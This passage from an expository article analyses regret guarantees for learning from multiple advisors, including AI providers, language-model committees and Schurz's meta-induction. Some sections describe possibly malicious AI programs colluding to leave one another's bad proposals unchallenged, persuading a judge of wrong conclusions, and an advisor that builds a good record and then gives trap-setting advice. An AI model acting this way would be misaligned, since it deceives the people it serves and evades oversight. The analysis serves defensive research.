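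Competition removes only the biases on which the advisors disagree. In the drug example, the doctor may also decide to prescribe nothing, which no company sponsors. The average then adds 0.1 to the value of every drug and 0 to the value of prescribing nothing. The best constant is halfway between these, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the doctor could lose up to 0.1. If every provider wanted users to spend more time with its system, adding providers wouldn't reduce that bias.

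The condition could also hold because providers try to match the user's goals and err in different ways. If each system's utility equals the user's on average, with independent errors, a large enough collection will satisfy the condition. For ten actions, ten states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof requires about 2,000 systems. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

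The February 2026 version of the paper includes several experiments. In one, GPT-4.1-mini with a fixed prompt played the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, while a hundred versions of the model with reworded prompts played the advisors. The best weighted combination of the advisors' ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single advisor. In a second experiment, the target was average human ratings of films, and the reduction was about 75%. A third found a similar advantage when combining nine language models to match individual people's answers to opinion polls.

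However, the simple average did worse than the best single advisor on the films. If the advisors' errors had been independent noise around the right ratings, averaging should have cancelled most of them out. The experiments also measure average error, but the condition limits the largest error.

Collina and colleagues tested the equilibrium result separately by computing equilibria of small games with up to six advisors. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, and it usually rose noticeably when a second advisor joined the first. The advisors in these games were tables of utilities, not trained models.

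The paper calls its analysis "highly stylized". It assumes that the user understands every system's behaviour and draws correct conclusions from its output, which is demanding for someone who needs advice. It also assumes that the providers commit only once. If they could keep adjusting their systems in response to one another, they would have room to collude as Braverman's advisors do.

### Learning from users who may lie

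An advisor can also influence the agent through the people who report how its advice turned out. For example, a merchant can pay for good reviews, and a website that learns from reviews will then recommend that merchant. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, looks for algorithms that protect honest users from this.

In each round the agent makes a decision for one user, who then reports the loss. An unknown set of users reports honestly, and the others may coordinate and report whatever they like. Because false reports can make the total loss look low, Christiano counts only the honest users' losses and compares them with what those users would have lost by following the best single advisor.

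His algorithms do nearly as well as if the honest users had known one another from the start and pooled their experience. If each user makes $k$ decisions and a fraction $\alpha$ of users is dishonest, the average additional regret per user is roughly of order

$$\sqrt{k\alpha}.$$

If each user makes 100 decisions and 10% of users are dishonest, this is 3.2 per user, or 0.03 per decision, ignoring constants. If each user makes only one decision, it is 0.32, which offers little protection.

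Multiplying the damage allowed per user by the number of users and dividing by the number of dishonest ones gives the damage allowed per dishonest user, $\sqrt{k/\alpha}$. This is about 32 in the example. If only 1% of users are dishonest, the total damage allowed is smaller, but each dishonest user can do more, up to about 100.

For each advisor, Christiano runs a second learning algorithm that estimates how much each user's rounds should count towards that advisor's record. The algorithm represents uncertainty about which users belong together as a table with one entry for each pair of users, which a computer can handle. A more obvious method would be to create a copy of every advisor for every possible group of honest users and let each copy learn only from its own group, but 1,000 users can form about $10^{301}$ groups, far too many to store weights for.

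The bound improves if the agent knows something about how users are related, such as who is friends with whom. Then $\alpha$ becomes the share of honest users' friendships that are with dishonest users. Befriending thousands of honest users may be much harder than creating thousands of fake accounts. If fake accounts are 10% of users but only 0.1% of honest users' friends, the additional regret for a single decision falls from 0.32 to 0.03.

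The guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so the agent never has to decide who is honest. A group of people with unusual tastes gets the same protection. The guarantee doesn't help if honest users are mistaken about how the advice turned out, because the algorithm takes their reports as correct.

### Points, challenges and arguments

Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* is an informal proposal by Christiano for a harder case. He imagines ten programs with human-level abilities, of which one or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious. They do open-ended work, so nobody can simply score their answers. He suggests the following rules:

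1. Every program starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing time.
2. Any program may propose an action, claim that he would approve of it, and estimate how much he would pay for it.
3. Any other program may challenge the proposal or the estimate. The two then argue, and he decides who is right.
4. If no challenge succeeds, the system carries out the action and pays the proposer. If one does, the proposer pays the challenger and the action doesn't happen.

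A malicious program that keeps making harmful proposals should lose its points to helpful programs. The programs can also propose changes to the rules, so a helpful program that detects a loophole can propose a way to close it, but it must start with enough points for its proposal to prevail.

Christiano isn't sure that this would work, and thinks it depends almost entirely on the arguments. There could be a great many arguments, on extremely complicated questions, between programs that argue extremely well, and he wants to spend almost no time on them. One idea is for the programs to bet points on what he would believe after hearing both sides, so that he only has to look at claims on which they seriously disagree. But this rewards predicting his verdict, so a program that can persuade him of the wrong conclusion also wins the bet, just as a lenient judge can lead Hedge to the worse advisor.

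Christiano suspects that using the arguments to identify the helpful programs and remove the others could be especially difficult, because perhaps no program is helpful in every situation, or none can show that it is.

The proposal also relies on at least one program that aims to help. Christiano considers using programs that aim only to collect points, but says collusion then becomes a significant concern. Such programs could agree to share the points and leave one another's bad proposals unchallenged. A single helpful program can stop this by challenging those proposals, if he can recognise when it is right.

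### Building a record in order to use it later

An advisor can exploit an agent without help from the others by giving good advice until the agent relies on it, then pursuing its own aims. The Hedge weights determine how long its influence lasts.

Suppose advisor B has a loss of 0.2 in every round. Advisor A has a loss of only 0.1 in the first 2,000 of 10,000 rounds, which gives it a lead of 200. With the usual learning rate for two advisors, $\eta = 0.0235$, the agent now follows A with a probability of 99.1%. If A then turns bad and loses $b$ more than B per round, the probability of following it after $s$ bad rounds is

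$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(200-bs)}}.$$

| A's loss after turning bad | Falls to 90% after | Falls to 50% after | Falls to 10% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 rounds | 250 rounds | 367 rounds |
| 0.5 | 356 rounds | 667 rounds | 978 rounds |
| 0.3 | 1,067 rounds | 2,000 rounds | 2,933 rounds |

*Probability that Hedge follows advisor A.*

A keeps its influence for much longer if its advice becomes only slightly worse than B's, but the total damage is nearly the same in all three cases. Compared with following B, the agent loses about 200 after A turns bad, which is the size of the lead A had built up. It had already gained about 171 from A's good advice, so its regret over the whole run is about 29, well within the bound of 59. Under Hedge, an advisor that turns bad can do only a little more harm than the good it did earlier.

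An agent that discounts old losses reacts faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, A's lead cannot exceed 10, however long it behaves well. The probability of following A then falls to 50% after 12 rounds if A's loss rises to 1, and after 69 rounds if it rises to 0.3. But the agent also forgets bad advice quickly, so A can soon regain its influence and repeat the same behavior.

These figures assume that the recorded losses measure the real damage. But A can choose when to turn bad, so it can build its lead on low-stakes decisions and then give bad advice on one where the harm is far greater than the loss scale allows for. The agent follows that first bad recommendation with a probability of 99.1%. If the recommendation leads into a trap, A doesn't need any influence afterwards.

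## When the guarantee is used as a reason to trust

An agent with low regret usually ends up following whichever advisor has done best, which can seem like a reason to trust that advisor. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives the most developed argument of this kind. He uses regret theorems to defend induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue.

### From track records to induction

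David Hume argued 250 years ago that nobody can justify induction without circular reasoning. Concluding that induction will keep working because it has worked so far is itself an induction. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats an old point that the same kind of circular argument also supports the opposite method, counter-induction. Counter-induction has failed so far, so by counter-induction it will succeed from now on.

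Schurz bases his case for induction on optimality rather than reliability (predicting better than chance). If events were pure noise, no method would be reliable, and no argument can rule out such a world in advance. A method can still be optimal there by being "the best of a bad lot". Hans Reichenbach had tried to show directly that induction is optimal, but he couldn't rule out a clairvoyant who does better.

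The solution is to apply induction to the track records of prediction methods, which Schurz calls meta-induction. If a clairvoyant really does see the future, the meta-inductivist will soon rely on the clairvoyant. Her rule is Hedge, except that she predicts the weighted average of all the methods' predictions instead of following one at random. With $m$ methods, her average score after $n$ rounds is at most

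$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

below that of the best one. For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.027.

The whole argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can prove in advance that any method is reliable.
2. Weighting the accessible methods by past success is nearly as good as using the best of them, whatever happens.
3. Inductive methods, especially those of science, have been the most successful so far.
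4. We are therefore justified in relying on induction.

The regret theorem proves only step 2. Step 1 is a philosophical claim and step 3 is an empirical one. Step 4 also assumes that a good reason to use the weighting rule is a good reason to use the method it currently favours. Henderson (2023) questions this assumption in *Crossing Levels*. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* grants step 2 but finds significant obstacles in the steps after it.

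Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks the argument "goes a long way" but needs a very strong version of step 3. A weaker version is not enough because a small lead leaves most of the weight on the other methods. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, a method that leads nine equal rivals by 100 points has 89% of the weight. If it leads by 20 points, it has only 21%, so the meta-inductivist mostly follows the others.

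Sterkenburg also objects that the argument justifies relying on science only for now, because the track records may change. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts this and replies that every confirmed scientific theory is in the same position. He takes more seriously a second version of the objection, that the theorem concerns only the next event. He responds by extending the method to predictions about the more distant future, though he concedes that it cannot justify laws claimed to hold forever.

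### A pool that grows

The theorem compares the meta-inductivist only with methods she can consult. Schurz considers this restriction harmless because a method is of no use if nobody can obtain its predictions. But people keep inventing methods, and she may later be able to consult one that is unavailable now. Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the justification therefore needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool of methods.

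Schurz replies that the theorem extends to growing pools if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Putting the pool's current size into the bound shows roughly how much growth weakens the guarantee. If ten new methods arrive in every round, there are 100,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound is 0.06. If a pool of ten doubles every hundred rounds, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.15, and it stays near that level however long the run is.

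His formula for the condition, that $m(n)/e^n$ goes to zero, seems too weak. It allows a pool of $2^n$ methods, which after 100 rounds could include one for every possible sequence of the next 100 yes-or-no outcomes. If those outcomes were coin tosses, one of the methods would be right every time, while the agent would be right about half the time. The condition should be that $(\ln m(n))/n$ goes to zero.

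Methods that nobody has ever used cause a different problem. One such method agrees with ordinary induction until today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow. It has the same record as induction, so past success cannot separate the two. Schurz answers that the meta-inductivist needs to track only the basic methods, here induction and its opposite. A variant of the meta-inductivist's rule then does nearly as well as any sequence of basic methods, provided the switches between methods become rarer over time. Fixed share has the same kind of guarantee. If the pattern breaks tomorrow, the meta-inductivist will see induction begin to fail and can switch.

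### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict step 2. In their simplest form, they give every possible sequence of yes/no outcomes equal weight. Whatever has happened so far, "yes" comes next in half the sequences and "no" in the other half. Every method, from scientific forecasting to blind guessing, is therefore right half the time when averaged over all the sequences.

David Wolpert, who introduced the no-free-lunch theorems, denies that they depend on giving every sequence the same probability. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he says that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" under which one method beats another as under which it loses, where a prior is an assignment of probabilities made before any evidence arrives.

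Schurz replies that averaging evenly over priors amounts to giving every sequence the same probability after all, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Among all sequences of 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes, fewer than one in $10^{23}$ contain at least 55% "yes", so the average gives almost no weight to sequences in which always saying "yes" would be right that often. The regret theorem needs no prior because it holds for each sequence separately. On a typical sequence from the no-free-lunch average, ordinary methods and the meta-inductivist are both right about half the time.

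Wolpert and Schurz disagree less about the mathematics than their exchange suggests. Wolpert accepts that some methods have another kind of advantage, which comes from correlations between methods' errors. He classes meta-induction as one of these methods. He accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that physics contradicts, but Schurz denies favouring any prior. Neither the regret theorem nor Wolpert's theorems give a reason to expect the real world to contain a successful method.

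### Short runs and single decisions

Schurz says the losses from learning become "quickly negligible" once there are more rounds than methods. This is optimistic, because the bound for ten methods is still 0.27 after 100 rounds. He argues that these losses are acceptable because the meta-inductivist does well when events are regular and avoids large losses when they are not, and he cites computer simulations he ran with Thorn. Someone with good reason to think a particular method suits the situation can add it to the pool. Adding an eleventh method raises the bound for 10,000 rounds only from 0.0269 to 0.0274.

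Averaging also requires predictions that can be averaged. If advisors with 70% of the weight recommend an operation and the rest advise against it, the patient must still choose one or the other. Hedge handles this by drawing an advisor at random, but its guarantee fails if the environment can predict the draw. Schurz considers it unacceptable to assume that the environment cannot do so, because he is answering Hume, who allows no assumptions about the world. He proposes a group of meta-inductivists who split in proportion to the weights, so that seven out of ten choose the operation. The guarantee then applies to the group's average score and does not protect a member who is always among those who choose wrongly.

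Schurz does not infer that a near-best method is reliable. He says that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods in the pool. His argument can therefore justify preferring induction to its rivals, but not expecting it to work. Similarly, low regret gives a user of AI advisors a reason to follow one advisor rather than another, but that may not be a good enough reason to follow any of them.

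### When the best advisor is not good enough

Suppose an investor has three advisors who are right 55%, 52% and 50% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, Hedge's regret bound is 74 mistakes more than the best advisor would make, so she can expect to be right at least 54.3% of the time. Even with this guarantee, she could still be wrong in nearly half of her decisions.

Whether this is good enough depends on the stakes. If she gains £1 when the advice is right and loses £1.50 when it is wrong, following the best advisor costs her an average of 12.5p per decision, or £1,250 in total. Her regret relative to the three advisors would be zero, but she would have done better to ignore them all.

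The best single advisor isn't a ceiling either. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Following any one of them gives 70%, and low regret towards each of them guarantees no more than that.

The agent can aim for the higher figure by treating the majority vote as a fourth advisor. This raises the regret bound from 74 to 83 and the guaranteed accuracy to about 77.6%. But the vote can be less accurate than the best advisor. If the three advisors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the agent should follow the first advisor alone.

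Hedge can also be used to find this out if every possible committee is treated as an advisor. Ten advisors can form 1,023 committees, which gives a regret bound of 186, or less than 0.02 per round. This requires full feedback, but the advisors' errors don't have to be independent. If the advisors share mistakes, as language models often do, the best committee may be little better than the best advisor.

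### Learning the best committee of language models

*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, NeurIPS 2025) measures regret against the best committee instead of the best single advisor. It assumes that questions come from a fixed distribution, that the advisors' errors are independent, and that the agent learns whether each advisor was right. The best committee with equal votes then consists of the most accurate advisors, and the agent only has to find out how many to include.

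Their first algorithm starts with all the models. When it is confident that one model is more accurate than another, it checks whether the less accurate models could still improve the vote and drops them if not. With $N$ models, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{N \ln T}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two models. For five models at least 0.031 apart, this is about 48,000 after 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee becomes informative only in much longer runs. The second algorithm gives more accurate models more votes. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round that can become very hard when there are many models.

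| Questions | Number of models | Best committee | New algorithm | Other bandit method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 9 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 60.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 69.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The first row is for the algorithm with equal votes, the others for the one with unequal votes.*

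Both algorithms reached the accuracy of the best committee. But the comparisons were with other bandit methods, not with the best single model, so they don't show how much voting adds.

Liu and Etesami say that their guarantees remain valid when errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only the models' individual accuracies. Relying only on those accuracies is also a weakness, because the algorithms can't detect which models fail together. Suppose models A and B nearly always give the same answer and are right 72% of the time, while C and D are right 70% of the time and err independently. A committee of the three most accurate models contains both A and B, which outvote the third member, so it is right about 72% of the time. A committee of A, C and D would be right 79% of the time.

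### Comparing advisors by subject

An advisor's overall record may also not show which subjects it is good at. Suppose half of a user's questions are about tax and half about health. Advisor A is always right about tax but only 20% of the time about health, and advisor B is the reverse. Advisor C is right 70% of the time in both subjects. A and B are each right 60% of the time overall, so Hedge learns to follow C, and the user gets the right answer 70% of the time. She would always get it if she followed A on tax and B on health.

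She can run a separate copy of Hedge for each subject. With $S$ subjects, the combined regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,T}{2}\ln N},$$

now measured against the best advisor in each subject. For two subjects, three advisors and 10,000 questions, this is 105 instead of 74. The user therefore gets at least 99% right on average.

Finer divisions make the benchmark stronger but leave less evidence for each comparison. With 100 subjects, the regret bound is 741, or 0.074 per question. If every question is its own subject, the agent learns nothing. Dividing is worthwhile when the advisors' strengths differ between subjects by more than the extra regret. The user also has to recognise the subject before she chooses an advisor.

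For the same reason, step 3 of Schurz's argument doesn't establish that induction has the best record on every subject. A meta-inductivist would have to compare the records subject by subject.

### Adding a safe option

The investor with the three poor advisors can also choose not to invest. This always earns £0, and she can add it to Hedge's pool as a fourth advisor. The regret bound for four advisors over 10,000 decisions is 83, in units of £2.50, the difference between the best and worst results of a decision. Her expected loss is therefore at most £208, even if the other three advisors are always wrong.

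This guarantee is absolute because she knows in advance what the safe option will earn. The option must also be available on the same terms in every round, whatever she did before. An index fund doesn't qualify, since adding it to the pool guarantees only that she will do nearly as well as the market, which may crash. The £208 limit applies to her expected total, so it doesn't protect her from a single decision with much higher stakes.

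### How firm a floor can be

In *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues ask whether an agent can avoid doing even slightly worse than the average of all the advisors. An agent can match that average in expectation by picking an advisor at random every time.

Hedge doesn't always do this. Suppose two advisors take turns being right for 10,000 rounds. Both have a total of 5,000, so their average is also 5,000, but Hedge's expected total is about 29 lower. This is because after the first advisor is right, Hedge follows it with slightly more than 50% probability in the next round, when it is wrong. Adding the average as a third advisor reduces the shortfall only to about 25.

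Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every algorithm whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the two advisors' totals. Let one advisor be right in every round, and let $\rho$ be the number of rounds until the agent follows it with probability $2/3$. By then the agent's regret relative to the best advisor is at least about $\rho/3$. The probability of following that advisor started at $1/2$ or less, so it must have risen by at least $1/(6\rho)$ in some round.

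An adversary can now move the advisor's lead back and forth across that step. The agent raises its probability of following the advisor just before the advisor is wrong and lowers it just before the advisor is right. This adds $1/(6\rho)$ to its regret against the average every two rounds, so that regret is of order $T/\rho$ over the whole run. The product of the two regrets is therefore at least of order $T$, and a slower learning rate can only trade one for the other.

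Their solution, Phased Aggression, changes how much the agent relies on Hedge as the run goes on. It works for any fixed mixture of advisors, so the benchmark can also be a single safe option. Let $R$ be Hedge's regret bound:

1. Follow Hedge with probability $1/R$, and otherwise take the safe option.
2. When some advisor has done better than the safe option by $2R$ since the last restart, restart Hedge and double the probability of following it.
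3. Repeat the second step until the agent follows Hedge all the time.

While the agent follows Hedge with probability $s/R$, it can fall behind the safe option by at most $s$. Each earlier phase put it ahead by at least that phase's value of $s$, and these values add up to $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + s/2 = s-1$. Its total expected shortfall is therefore never more than 1.

In return, the agent is slower to benefit from a good advisor. Its regret towards the best advisor can reach $2R$ in each phase. For the investor, $R$ is 83 and there can be eight phases, so the bound is 1,332, or £3,330, compared with £208 for Hedge.

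| Best advisor is right | Result of following it throughout | Hedge guarantees | Phased Aggression guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | −£1,250 | −£208 | −£2.50 |
| 70% | £2,500 | £2,292 | −£2.50 |
| 80% | £5,000 | £4,792 | £1,670 |

*Lowest expected total over 10,000 decisions, with not investing as the safe option.*

Hedge seems the better choice for an investor who can afford to lose £208. Even-Dar and colleagues also prove that some such loss is unavoidable, since any algorithm that keeps its regret towards the best advisor to order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some sequence, have regret of that order towards the average.

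Schurz's meta-inductivist also has a safe option. For yes-or-no events, where the score is 1 minus the distance between the prediction and the outcome, a method that always predicts 1/2 scores exactly 1/2 in every round. If she includes it in her pool, her average score cannot fall far below 1/2, even on sequences where, as Schurz notes, ordinary induction scores 0. But blind guessing also scores 1/2 on average, and he calls a method reliable only if it does better. No prediction can guarantee more than 1/2, because predicting $p$ scores $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it doesn't.
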